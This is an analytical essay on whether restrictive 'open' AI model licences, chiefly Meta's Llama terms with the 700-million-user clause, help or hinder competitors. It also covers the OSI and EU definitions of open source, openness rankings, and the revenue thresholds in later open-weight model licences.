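# Open-washing and competition: do restrictive "open" AI licences like Llama's help rivals?

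## What the Llama licence allows and forbids

Llama is a family of large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write, answer questions and produce code. Meta released the first Llama in 2023 and has let outsiders download later versions. It has called the models open source, but its terms bar some companies and some uses. Critics accuse Meta of open-washing, which means claiming credit for openness for a release that withholds important parts or rights.

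The dispute over Llama's licence is partly about the word "open" and partly about competition. A company that gives away an expensive model helps everyone who could not afford to build one, including its rivals. If it attaches conditions, it can withhold that help from the rivals it fears most. Licences like Llama's could therefore both strengthen Meta's competitors and hold them back. To judge which effect is larger, we have to start with the terms, which people often misquote.

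A download of Llama consists mainly of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Weights are enough to run the model and adapt it to new work. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, regardless of its licence or what else its developer holds back. Some developers release weights under a permissive licence, a standard text such as MIT or Apache 2.0 that allows nearly any use if the user keeps the copyright and licence notices. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama. Many businesses don't download weights and instead use a hosting provider, a company that runs a model on its own computers and sells access to it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all host Llama.

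### The Llama 4 licence, clause by clause

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), which took effect on 5 April 2025, lets licensees use, copy, modify and distribute the weights, code and documentation worldwide without paying royalties. Licensees own the modifications they make. They cannot transfer their licence to anyone else, which matters when one company buys another.

The licence's conditions begin when a company distributes Llama or a product containing it. The company must then supply a copy of the licence and "prominently display" the words "Built with Llama" on a website, user interface, blog post, about page or product manual. Meta says in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that a mention in the first few sentences of an about page is acceptable, but one in a footnote to a four-page article is not.

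The naming rule goes further than the badge. Anyone who uses Llama or its outputs to create, train or improve another AI model, and then distributes that model, must put "Llama" at the start of its name. Meta gives the example of a developer who uses Llama 3.1-405B, a very large earlier version, to write some of the training data for a new model. That model's name must begin with Meta's trademark even if the model contains no part of Llama, and under clause 5 the goodwill from that use belongs to Meta. The rule does not apply to a company that keeps such a model in-house. It involves no payment, but it is a heavy burden for a rival laboratory that sells its models under its own brand.

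The licence also binds users to Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025). Much of the policy prohibits acts that are already crimes, such as terrorism, trafficking, fraud and writing malware. But it also rules out some lawful lines of business by forbidding the use of Llama 4 for military or nuclear applications, or in operating critical infrastructure, transportation technologies or heavy machinery. Meta's FAQ gives the example of an electric company, which may not use Llama to help run a city's grid but may use it for unrelated work. Anyone who wants to use Llama for a forbidden purpose can write to Meta, which considers requests case by case.

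At the end of the same policy, Meta withholds the licence for Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. End users in the EU may still use finished products that contain these models. Meta explains in its FAQ that the restriction depends on where the licensee is based. An American company may build on the multimodal models, even using developers in its EU office, and sell the result across the EU, but a company based in Paris may not build on them. The exclusion covers the whole Llama 4 generation, because both models Meta released, Scout and Maverick, are multimodal, and it gives firms based outside the EU an advantage in the EU market.

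Meta can end the licence if the licensee breaches a term, and the licensee must then delete the model. No clause lets Meta withdraw the licence from a user who keeps to the terms, so a rival that builds on Llama 4 does not depend on Meta's continued goodwill. However, the licence also ends on the day a licensee sues Meta or anyone else, alleging that Llama or its outputs infringe the licensee's intellectual property. A publisher that runs Llama in its newsroom would have to weigh that loss before going to court over the model.

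### The 700-million-user clause

Under Section 2, a licensee has no rights under the licence if its products and services, together with those of its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the model's release. For Llama 4, that month was March 2025. A licensee above this threshold gains rights only if Meta expressly grants them, and Meta may refuse "in its sole discretion".

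The clause counts a company's users whether or not they use Llama. A social network with 800 million users exceeds the limit even if it wants the model for a tool that only fifty employees will use. Meta includes users of hardware devices as well as apps and websites. The licence does not specify whether a person who uses two of a company's products counts once or twice.

Secondary accounts often get this user threshold wrong. OpenUK (2023), which represents Britain's open technology sector, wrote that the Llama 2 licence "caps use cases to 700 million users", as if the count covered users of the product built on Llama. The Verge's *Meta's AI research head wants open source licensing to change* (2023) mentioned "daily users" and a licence fee. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described a duty to talk to Meta "if you reach 700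 million people", which sounds like a limit that growing companies could later hit, although the licence sets a single test on a single date.

A company that had 750 million monthly users in March 2025 may not use Llama 4 without Meta's permission, and the licence sets no criteria, price or deadline for the decision. Even if the company fell to 300 million users by 2027, it would still need permission, because its March 2025 figure would still apply. The user threshold has one narrow exception, for anyone who receives Llama from another licensee inside an "integrated end user product", a phrase Meta does not define. The company's staff could therefore presumably use bought-in office software with Llama in it.

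A start-up with five million users in March 2025 that passes 700 million two years later can keep using Llama 4, because the licence counts only its users in March 2025. *Meta's new 'open source' Llama 2 AI model isn't so open after all* (Chan and Hays, 2023) reports that a Meta spokesperson confirmed this reading for Llama 2, saying that companies that grow past 700 million users can keep using the model if they obey the other terms. But each Llama version has come with its own licence and its own user count. If Meta released another model on the same terms, the start-up would need permission to use it, and without permission would be left with an ageing model.

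The licence is unclear about what happens when a giant buys a start-up that uses Llama. If the start-up remains a separate subsidiary, it can argue that it passed the test in section 2, because it had few users at release and the giant was not yet its affiliate. The licence also lacks a change-of-control clause, which is the usual way to end or reopen a contract when a company gets a new owner. But Meta never defines "affiliates" or fixes the date on which a company has to be one. Its lawyers could argue that the giant is an affiliate now, so the giant's users in March 2025 count and put the start-up over the limit. The start-up seems to have the stronger argument, because section 2 begins from the release date. If the giant instead absorbs the start-up, the ban on transfer means the giant would probably need a licence in its own name, and it fails the test for one. In either case, a careful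 buyer would want Meta's written consent before paying, which gives Meta some say over who acquires companies built on Llama.

The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* rejects the open-source label for Llama because of the threshold and the use policy.

### How the terms changed

Meta did not license the first Llama for commercial use. The threshold of 700 million monthly active users first appeared in the Llama 2 licence. Later licences keep that number and nearly the same wording, though Meta has changed other terms.

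| Version | Date | Using Llama to improve other language models | Naming rule | EU exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | Forbidden | None | None |
| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | Forbidden | "Llama 3" first, for models made with Llama itself | None |
| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | Allowed | "Llama" first, also for models made with its outputs | None |
| Llama 3.2 | 25 September 2024 | Allowed | As in 3.1 | Multimodal models |
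| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | Allowed | As in 3.1 | Multimodal models |

The entries in the third column mattered most to rival developers. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) barred licensees from using the model or its output "to improve any other large language model", with an exception for Llama 2 and its derivatives. That ruled out distilling Llama into a competing model. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually larger one. Zuckerberg told Patel that distillation can capture perhaps 90 or 95% of a big model's intelligence in a model a tenth of the size. If he is even roughly right, the ban denied rivals one of the most valuable uses of Llama.

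Meta (2024) kept the ban in Llama 3 and added the badge and an early form of the naming rule. Three months later the ban was gone. A line-by-line comparison, *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), has the whole subsection struck out and the words "any outputs or results" inserted into the naming rule. So it is only roughly true that Llama 3.1 replaced the ban with the naming rule. The rule already existed, and Meta stretched it over the ground that the ban had covered. In its FAQ, Meta confirms the result: from Llama 3.1 on, developers may train other models on Llama's outputs if they give the correct attribution. (The FAQ also describes the old ban as covering AI models of every kind, which is wider than the licence text.)

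Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) did not change these terms. The same version introduced the EU exclusion in its acceptable use policy, where a reader of the main licence could easily miss it.

### Who was over the line, and Meta's reasons

The licence names no companies, so journalists in 2023 worked from public user figures. Daring Fireball's *Facebook Releases Llama 2* (2023) put Apple, Google, Amazon and Microsoft over the threshold and quoted the analyst Ben Thompson on the less obvious cases of Snap, with 750 million monthly users, and Telegram, with 800 million. Robison (2023), in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, added TikTok, which was forecast to have 834 million that year, and the Chinese app WeChat. Twitter was below the threshold.

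Of these companies, Google and TikTok's owner ByteDance had their own AI models, but Snap was paying OpenAI to power its chatbot and might have benefited greatly from a free Llama. *The biggest AI release since ChatGPT*, a July 2023 newsletter from The Verge, concluded that Meta was in effect "boxing out" its largest independent competitors in social media. Meta would not tell the newsletter's author how it would decide on a request from a company of Snap's size, or what it would charge.

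Zuckerberg has been fairly frank about why Meta gives the models away. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2023), he told investors that outside developers find security flaws and make models cheaper to run, and that good engineers want to work where people build the tools everyone else uses. In April 2024 he told Patel that Meta expected to spend tens of billions of dollars or more on AI, so it would save billions if outsiders made the models 10% cheaper to run. He also wanted to keep a few owners of closed models from deciding what others may build, as he complained Apple and Google do on phones. These reasons don't commit Meta to releasing future models. Asked whether he would release one that had cost $10 billion, he replied, "As long as it's helping us then yeah."

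The main reason Zuckerberg has given for the threshold over the years is resale. If Microsoft, Amazon or Google sells access to Llama, Meta wants "some portion of the revenue", he said on the 2023 call. He did not expect this to bring in much money soon, and Susan Li, the finance chief, said Llama would not produce a separate line of enterprise revenue. By his 2024 interview with Patel, Meta had deals with "basically all" the major cloud companies for Llama 2, so the threshold had led them to negotiate without keeping the model off their services.

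Meta's press office gave Chan and Hays a different account, saying the licence balances open access with protections against misuse. Preventing misuse may explain the acceptable use policy, but it does not explain the limit on user numbers, since a firm with 750 million users is no more likely to write malware than one with 7 million.

The resale explanation is more believable, but it fits the clause badly. Meta could have required a separate agreement from anyone who sells access to Llama as a hosting provider, but it based the requirement on user numbers instead. That test covers the three big cloud providers because their owners also run enormous consumer businesses. It also covers Snap and Telegram, whose interest in Llama would have been chatbots for their own apps. Yet it exempts specialist hosts such as Groq and Cerebras, which resell Llama but have nothing like 700 million users.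 Rajesh Kandaswamy, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Robison that the clause looked like a way to stop large competitors from benefiting from Meta's work. The clause's wording supports his reading at least as well as Zuckerberg's.

Zuckerberg told Patel in 2025 that complaints about the licence came from open-source purists and that he had not seen companies turn Llama down over its threshold. He added that Meta would reconsider if good alternatives appeared and the licence began to drive users away. Meta's Muse Glimmer, which Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced in August, carries the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

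## What counts as open, and who decides

Something is open source, in the usual sense, if its owner lets anyone use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. Apache 2.0 is undisputedly an open-source licence, but people disagree about whether releasing a model's weights under it makes the model open source, and about whether Meta was ever entitled to call Llama open source.

Open-washing concerns how a company labels its model, so a company can impose restrictive licence terms without open-washing if it describes the model honestly. Gibney (2024), in *Not all ‘open source’ AI models are actually open*, quotes a Google spokesperson who says the company is "precise about the language" and labels its Gemma models open rather than open source. A company can also open-wash under a permissive licence such as MIT if it releases the weights, withholds everything that would show how it made them,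 and calls the result open source.

A rival that builds on a model is bound by its licence terms, whether or not the model is called open. The label could still affect competition indirectly, by earning a company lighter regulation or by drawing money and attention away from projects that share more.

### The software definition and Meta's answer

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, has maintained the Open Source Definition, the standard definition of open-source software, for more than two decades. Point 5 forbids a licence to discriminate against persons or groups, and point 6 forbids it to discriminate against fields of endeavour. Llama's user threshold breaks point 5 and its acceptable use policy breaks point 6. The Initiative defends point 6 by arguing that nobody can foresee what a technology will be good for. It cites the Linux kernel, which ended up in medical devices, aeroplanes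 and rockets because no licence term kept it out. It also objects to a clause telling users to obey the law, since laws conflict between countries and some are unjust. The Initiative does not question Meta's wish to limit Llama for competitive reasons, but says that a licence with such limits is no longer open source.

Meta kept the "open source" label, and the Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* accused it of open-washing over the Llama 3 series as well. The statement overstates Meta's partial EU exclusion by describing it as covering anyone in the European Union.

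Meta's best-known reply came in October 2024, when the Initiative published a separate definition for AI. "There is no single open source AI definition," a spokesperson said, adding that older definitions do not capture the complexity of today's models. Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024) reported the reply and noted that the Initiative cannot stop anyone from using the term. Meta has a point about the new definition, because experts disagree about what the "source" of a model is. But the reply does not answer the older objection. A clause that shuts out companies with 700 million users would also disqualify a spreadsheet program, so the complexity of AI models is not the problem. According to Longport's *What is Open Source AI*, Meta also repeated its earlier argument about misuse, which does at least address point 6.

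### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative built its Open Source AI Definition on four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms usable, a developer must release the system's parameters, including the weights, and the complete code for training and running it, including the code that filtered the data. The developer must also supply "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". This description must explain where the data came from and how the developer chose, labelled and filtered it. It must also list the data that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties, with directions for getting it.

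The skilled-person test is loose because the definition does not specify how similar a system must be to count as "substantially equivalent". The draft wording in the Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* allowed the skilled person to use "the same or similar data", but the final text drops that phrase without replacing it with a measure of equivalence.

No one gives official rulings on which AI systems count as open, either. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says that the organisation reviews legal documents and will not review individual AI systems. Volunteers did test real models against the definition. They passed Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5, most of which came from non-profit or research groups, and failed Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral. The Initiative says these results are not certifications.

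Many people had expected the definition to require the training data itself. The Open Source Initiative argued that such a rule would make a model's status depend on local copyright law. Its main example is The Pile, the dataset behind the Pythia models, which its hosts took down after an alleged copyright infringement. The Pile appears to be legal to share in Japan, so under such a rule Pythia could be open source only there, and could lose that status once the dataset was no longer available. Some training methods, such as federated learning, never assemble a dataset that a developer could release.

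The Open Source Initiative also wants open-source AI to exist in medicine, where privacy law forbids sharing patient records. A developer could describe its records closely enough for another hospital to assemble a matching set from its own patients. Data that anyone may lawfully copy and pass on is a different matter, and the FAQ insists that developers share it. (The definition itself asks only for a list.)

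Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) describes objections from critics who found the compromise too loose and others who found it too strict. Advocates of open data regard the definition as itself a form of open-washing, because it lets a developer claim openness while keeping the data closed. Supporters of responsible AI licences, which permit most uses but forbid a list of harmful ones, object from the other side. The definition excludes all models under such licences, which are a substantial share of those openly available.

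Open Future, a European think tank, accepts that requiring open data would have held developers back, since there isn't enough openly licensed material to train a large model. It would have preferred a standard with tiers, like the Linux Foundation's, or a different name, so that "open source" was reserved for models with open data.

The Open Source Initiative's argument for not requiring developers to share training data seems sound where the law prevents sharing, but it does not excuse a company that won't describe its data. Describing the data does carry a legal risk, as the Initiative acknowledges. It suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic trained on the same questionable material as the open projects, but a plaintiff would find that much harder to prove.

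### Scoring openness by degrees

Two language scientists at Radboud University think a yes-or-no test is the wrong way to judge openness. Their paper, *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024), rates 40 text generators and 6 image generators whose makers call them open on 14 dimensions. For text models, five cover the availability of code, data and weights, six cover documentation, and three cover access, including the licence. A model gets one point for each dimension that is open, half a point for each that is partly open and nothing for each that is closed. Anyone can submit a judgement with a link to the evidence, and an expert reviews it before publication.

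Liesenfeld and Dingemanse demonstrate their method on Llama 2 and BloomZ, a model from BigScience, a large and mostly academic collaboration. BigScience released the code for training, fine-tuning and running BloomZ, documented its data in detail and published peer-reviewed papers on it, including one estimating its carbon footprint. The only code Meta released for Llama 2 was scripts for running it. Meta described the training data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources" and did not disclose the more than one million human comparisons it used for fine-tuning. Even access to the weights required a consent form. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse conclude that only BloomZ has a substantial claim to be open source and that Llama is "at best" open-weight. They found Llama 3 no more open than Llama 2, and placed Meta in the lower ranks of their table along with Google, Microsoft, Cohere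 and Mistral. In the six-model extract that Gibney printed, Llama 3 comes last.

Their argument for grading is mostly about lobbying. If openness is judged by the licence alone, a company can put an approved licence on the weights, the part of a model that reveals least, and be counted as open. They compare this with fair-trade coffee, where large buyers such as Starbucks and Nestlé adopted the standard and then weakened it. They made the same argument on the Initiative's forum, where one of them warned in *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* that a definition vague about data "risks being toothless".

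Companies will lobby over a score too, as the pair admit, by arguing for more weight on the dimensions that are easiest to satisfy. A regulator that wants to grant an exemption still has to choose a cutoff score.

The two researchers now run the European Open Source AI Index (Dingemanse and Liesenfeld, 2025), which applies the method to newer models. The edition of 27 August 2026 ranks 123 entries. The Chinese university model YuLan-Mini comes first, followed by Apertus, from Switzerland, and then BloomZ and OLMo. Llama 4 is 86th, and Alibaba's Qwen is 118th. Long stretches of the list run in reverse alphabetical order, which suggests that many models are tied, so a gap of a few places probably means nothing.

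For questions about competition, the bigger weakness is the weighting. The 2024 study counted all 14 dimensions equally for simplicity, so a peer-reviewed paper counts for as much as the right to use the model. A developer that opened everything but barred its main competitor in the licence would lose one point out of 14. A developer that released only its weights, under an MIT licence, would earn about three points, yet the competitor would much rather have that model.

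People who work with models don't seem to value the dimensions of openness equally either. Kalra and Dingemanse (2025) report on a survey in which music-AI researchers rated code, weights and documentation as more essential than other items. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* suits commercial purposes better because it scores availability (weights and licence) separately from transparency (data and methods), so a company choosing a model to build on could look mainly at the availability score.

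The limited evidence suggests that the European index's ranking does not predict which models other developers use. The preliminary licence study *open source ai discovery* found in 2025 that Qwen was the most popular base model in its sample, though Qwen ranks near the bottom of the index. Llama's position is similar. The index itself lists a Llama model as the base for at least 17 entries from other developers, including NVIDIA, Microsoft and Stanford. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld designed the index to show what outsiders can inspect and reproduce, and it seems reasonable to use it for that, but it is a poor guide to rivalry.

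### Four models under both tests

The Initiative's definition and the index often agree on which models are most open, but not always. BloomZ ranks third in the index but fails the definition because its responsible AI licence forbids some uses. CrystalCoder passed the volunteers' check, but Crystal, which is from the same laboratory and appears to be the same model, ranks 111th in the index. The table shows how both tests treat four kinds of release. The last is a fully open model, meaning one whose developer releases weights, training data and training code under terms that do not restrict use.

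| Model | Open Source AI Definition | European index, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Fails on licence, data information and training code | 86th of 123 |
| DeepSeek R1 (MIT licence) | Fails on data information | 66th |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Fails on licence | Not listed; the earlier Kimi K2.5 is 82nd |
| OLMo 3 (Ai2) | Should pass, as an earlier OLMo did | 4th |

The European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 4* entry rates the model poorly on nearly everything except its model card and packaging. It records that Meta named only broad categories of training data, including public Facebook and Instagram posts, and released code for running the model but not for training it.

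The Open Source Initiative has not ruled on DeepSeek R1, but it wrote that Llama, Mistral, Grok and Falcon would fail its standard even under approved licences, because their developers did not share information about their training data. R1 would fail for the same reason. Calling R1 open source is therefore an overstatement by the Initiative's standard, but competitors lose no rights as a result. R1's MIT licence lets companies of any size, including those Meta shut out of Llama, run it, sell it and train on its answers.

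Moonshot, a Chinese company, restricts what some businesses may do with Kimi K3, so the model fails the definition. But Moonshot accurately calls it "open weight", so it is not a case of open-washing. Of the four, only Llama 4 has both restrictive terms and a maker that has called its models open source.

### What the label is worth in European law

The EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from part of its rules for general-purpose AI, so the term "open source" has legal consequences there. Gibney quotes Dingemanse predicting in 2024 that the term would take on "unprecedented legal weight".

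The exemption is fairly modest. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it relieves a developer of three duties: keeping technical documentation for regulators, supplying documentation to companies that build on the model, and, for developers based outside the EU, appointing a representative there. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Models that pose "systemic risk" get no exemption. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities for such risk once its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold.

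That limit excludes the models for which the exemption would matter most. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, made this point in September about Muse Spark 1.3, then Meta's most capable model. Meta had not yet decided whether to release the model's weights. Releasing them would not exempt a model of that class.

The licence is decisive for smaller models. In its July guidelines on how it interprets the Act, the European Commission (2025) lists "usage restrictions triggered by user scale thresholds" among the terms that disqualify a licence, such as requiring extra licensing above a set number of monthly active users. The guidelines do not name Meta, but Llama's licence has such a clause. Charging for use above a certain scale also disqualifies a model, because the Commission treats that as making money from the model.

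The Commission's test is looser than the Initiative's in other respects. It allows proportionate safety restrictions that do not unfairly target particular users, so BloomZ's licence might pass. It also requires only the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, not the training data or training code, so DeepSeek R1's licence would qualify. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse had feared that companies would lobby the EU into accepting a weak, licence-based test. The Commission was strict on user thresholds, but it left open the route they worried about most, releasing bare weights under an approved licence.

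The European Commission's guidelines are not law, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025, as Llama 4 was, have until August 2027 to comply. Meta's EU exclusion probably does not exempt it from the Act. Under the guidelines, a developer avoids responsibility for a model that others bring into the EU only if it has clearly ruled out distribution and use there, including inside other companies' products, and Meta expressly lets Europeans use other companies' products that contain its model.

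The software developer Willison (2025), in *Maybe Meta's Llama claims to be open source*, found it credible that Meta kept using the term partly to win this exemption. He also cited Steve O'Grady's objection that Meta was already stretching "open source" in 2017, with a custom licence for its React software. The exemption may have given Meta an extra reason to keep the label, but it can't have been the original one. Since July 2025 it has been a weak reason, because the Commission looks at the licence terms and ignores the developer's label.

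### Whether open-washing starves more open projects

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse make the most direct claim that open-washing harms competition. They argue that when large companies take credit for openness without doing the work, it "sucks up the oxygen" and makes it harder for smaller, truly open projects to find funding. They add that some small developers have stopped building their own models and now adapt Meta's or Mistral's.

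The claim is plausible, but they argue for it without testing it. They recorded how open each model is. A test would need something like figures on grants, investment, staff or users for open projects before and after a Llama release, and they collected none. Newcomers such as Apertus and OLMo 3 keep arriving at the top of their index, which shows that someone still pays for fully open models, though there might have been more of them without Llama.

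Another problem is that any harm to rivals may come mostly from Llama's free weights rather than from the "open source" label. A small laboratory that gives up training its own model because Llama is free and good would presumably do the same if Meta had called Llama "open weight" from the start. The label could matter more to a funder who believes that Meta already provides open-source AI and sees no need to pay for another version, but the study gives no examples of such a decision. Free weights can also help the projects that the pair want to protect. Ai2, the non-profit that makes OLMo, built another of its models, Tülu, on Llama 3.1.

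## Which rivals a restrictive licence helps and which it holds back

A company can compete with Meta by building applications on a model, as Snap does with its chatbot, by hosting models, as Groq does, or by making its own models. OpenAI does all three. A licence term can be no burden in one of these markets and a heavy burden in another.

The case that restrictive licences still promote competition rests on three premises:

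1. Free weights cut the cost of entering a market.
2. The licence admits the firms that could challenge the incumbents.
3. Users are safe if the licensor changes course.

If all three hold, Llama can fail every definition of open source and still be good for competition.

### Companies that build applications

Free weights cut entry costs because a start-up that wants to sell, for example, a legal research assistant doesn't have to train a language model first. But it still has to run one, and the best open-weight models have become enormous. The weights of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, take up 1.56 terabytes. Analysts expect few customers to run it on their own machines, according to *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*, an August Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post. Most application companies will therefore rent such a model from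 a hosting provider, and their savings will depend on how hard the providers compete.

Closed models can be cheap too. Quartz (2026) reports that Meta first charged businesses for access to one of its models in July 2026. The model, Muse Spark 1.1, was closed and cost $1.25 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $4.25 per million output tokens. Zuckerberg put that at roughly a quarter of what Anthropic and OpenAI charge for comparable models. Moonshot charges $3 and $15 for K3, though the comparison is rough because the two models differ in ability. A start-up that only wants inexpensive answers may therefore not need open weights, but having them would let it adapt the model and keep running it whatever the developer does next.

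It is harder to say whether Llama's licence lets the right firms use the model. On one view, the 700-million-user threshold only denies the largest companies a free model. Google, Amazon and Microsoft can train a model or pay for one, and a start-up gains if its largest competitors must pay for what it gets free. On the other view, which The Verge's newsletter took in 2023, the threshold excludes the challengers with the widest reach. To draw people away from Meta's apps, a company needs an app that hundreds of millions of people already use. Snap and Telegram had such an app in 2023, unlike the start-ups that the licence admitted.

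The first view seems right about Google and the second about Snap. But Snap could still buy from OpenAI, so the licence did it only limited harm, and that harm has shrunk as substitutes have appeared. DeepSeek V4 Pro is available under the MIT licence, according to *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, an analysis by Tencent's technology news service on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. Tencent, whose WeChat app put it over Llama's user threshold, now publishes its own model under Apache 2.0.

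Adoption figures show that many developers wanted Llama, but not that it produced strong challengers. Zuckerberg announced in March 2025 that Llama had passed a billion downloads, but one company's servers can download the same model many times, and a download doesn't show whether anyone won a customer from Meta or OpenAI. The evidence from 2026 is mostly about Chinese developers. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $100 million in early March, a month after it released Kimi K2.5, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, writes that Western open-weight models get far more adoption than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, even though the Chinese models usually come out first.

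### What Llama users kept when Meta changed course

Meta changed course in April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, described the model as a closed alternative to the Llama strategy and as Meta's first AI model in a year. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, called it a bellwether for Zuckerberg's spending on AI.

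Meta partly reversed that decision within months. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model derived from Muse Spark, under Apache 2.0. On 15 October it released Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter version of Muse Spark 1.2, under a custom licence. Days earlier it had launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it keeps closed. Wang, who leads Meta's AI laboratory, said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

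Llama users kept what they had already downloaded and the right to use it. Meta still lists Llama 3 and Llama 4 on its developer site beside the Muse models. A company that rents a closed model has much less protection, because its product can stop working when the supplier retires the model.

Llama users could no longer expect a successor. They waited sixteen months after Llama 4 for another open-weight language model from Meta, and the one that came was small. Muse Spark Open is a real upgrade, but Lambert places it behind two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) describes Meta's own benchmark table, in which the model scored 76.4 on a coding test against K3's 85 but beat every listed rival at choosing and using software tools. So the third premise is true of the model a user already has but false of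 the later models it will need, which matter a great deal in a field that moves this fast.

Competition authorities had worried about this pattern before it happened. In June 2023 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned of "open first, closed later" tactics. A company attracts users with open releases, builds up data and scale, and then closes its ecosystem to lock customers in and competitors out. (Commission staff were warmer in July 2024, writing that open-weight models could reduce costs and increase consumer choice.)

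Meta's conduct in early 2026 fits the sequence but little of the mechanism. A company running Llama on its own computers sends Meta no stream of data. It can also switch to Qwen or DeepSeek by retesting and retuning its product, which is tedious but far from lock-in. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* attributes the return to open weights to customers, who faced surging costs for running AI and wanted control of their models. If that is right, Meta reopened partly because its users could switch to other models. The Commission's warning would apply more strongly to a developer whose open models had no good substitutes.

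### Hosting and the $20 million threshold

Llama's user threshold exempts specialist hosts, but Moonshot's revenue threshold for Kimi K3 is aimed at hosting providers. The clause, reproduced in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), applies to any licensee that runs a "Model as a Service business", directly or through an affiliate, if the licensee and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. Such a company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 "for any commercial purpose".

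A specialist host with total revenue of $19 million a year can download K3, sell access to it and keep all the proceeds. A large cloud company that has never hosted a model is over the $20 million threshold on its first day, because the clause counts all of the group's revenue, including sales of advertising or office software. The rule therefore favours the small host, but only until its revenue grows by about 6%, when it too must negotiate. By contrast, a start-up that outgrows Llama's user threshold keeps its rights to the version it has. The newsletter Interconnected calls the $20 million figure "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

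This clause does not apply to a company if nobody in its group sells access to models. A social network of this kind with 800 million users can put K3 in its own app without a separate agreement, but would need Meta's permission to use Llama 4. However, "any commercial purpose" seems to cover more than hosting. Read literally, the clause would require a retailer whose sister company runs a cloud to get Moonshot's agreement before using K3 in customer service, although an independent retailer could do so without one.

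Meta adopted a similar revenue threshold for Muse Spark Open. Its announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), mentions only "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model free. Riley reports that a company selling the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. Lambert gives the figure as $20 million a month, which would exempt a host earning $100 million a year. Riley's version is more likely to be right because it closely follows the K3 clause. The older Kimi K2 licence did use a monthly figure of $20 million, but only to require Moonshot AI's larger users to display the model's name.

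Other Chinese developers have set different conditions, according to 华尔街见闻's analysis, and the table puts them beside the terms of Llama, K3 and Muse.

| Model | Who needs separate permission | What the developer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Companies with over 700 million monthly users in March 2025 | A licence at Meta's discretion |
| Kimi K3 | Hosts with group revenue over $20 million in 12 months | An agreement with Moonshot |
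| Muse Spark Open | Hosts with revenue over $20 million, probably in 12 months | An agreement with Meta |
| Qwen, under its new licence | Large hosts and large sellers of AI work assistants | A commercial licence from Alibaba |
| MiniMax | Commercial users above a set revenue | Written authorisation |
| GLM-5.3 | Hosts with group revenue over $10 billion in 12 months | A security review by its developer, Z.AI |
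| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nobody | Nothing beyond the MIT licence's notices |

Of these, Qwen's new licence could do the most to hold back application companies. Alibaba defines an AI work assistant to include standalone coding tools and office software, so a successful coding start-up might have to negotiate even if it never hosts a model for others. Z.AI's threshold is so high that it can affect only the largest clouds, and Z.AI asks them for a safety check rather than money.

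### Revenue sharing and the price of Kimi K3

Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from K3 services, three people familiar with the talks told Reuters in August. The talks were at an early stage, and the companies had not settled how to split the revenue, what data Moonshot would see or how to audit the number of tokens sold. Large clouds often sell many services in one discounted contract, which makes it hard to tell how much of a customer's payment is for K3. Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller clouds, and Alibaba was seeking revenue shares from major users of its own new model.

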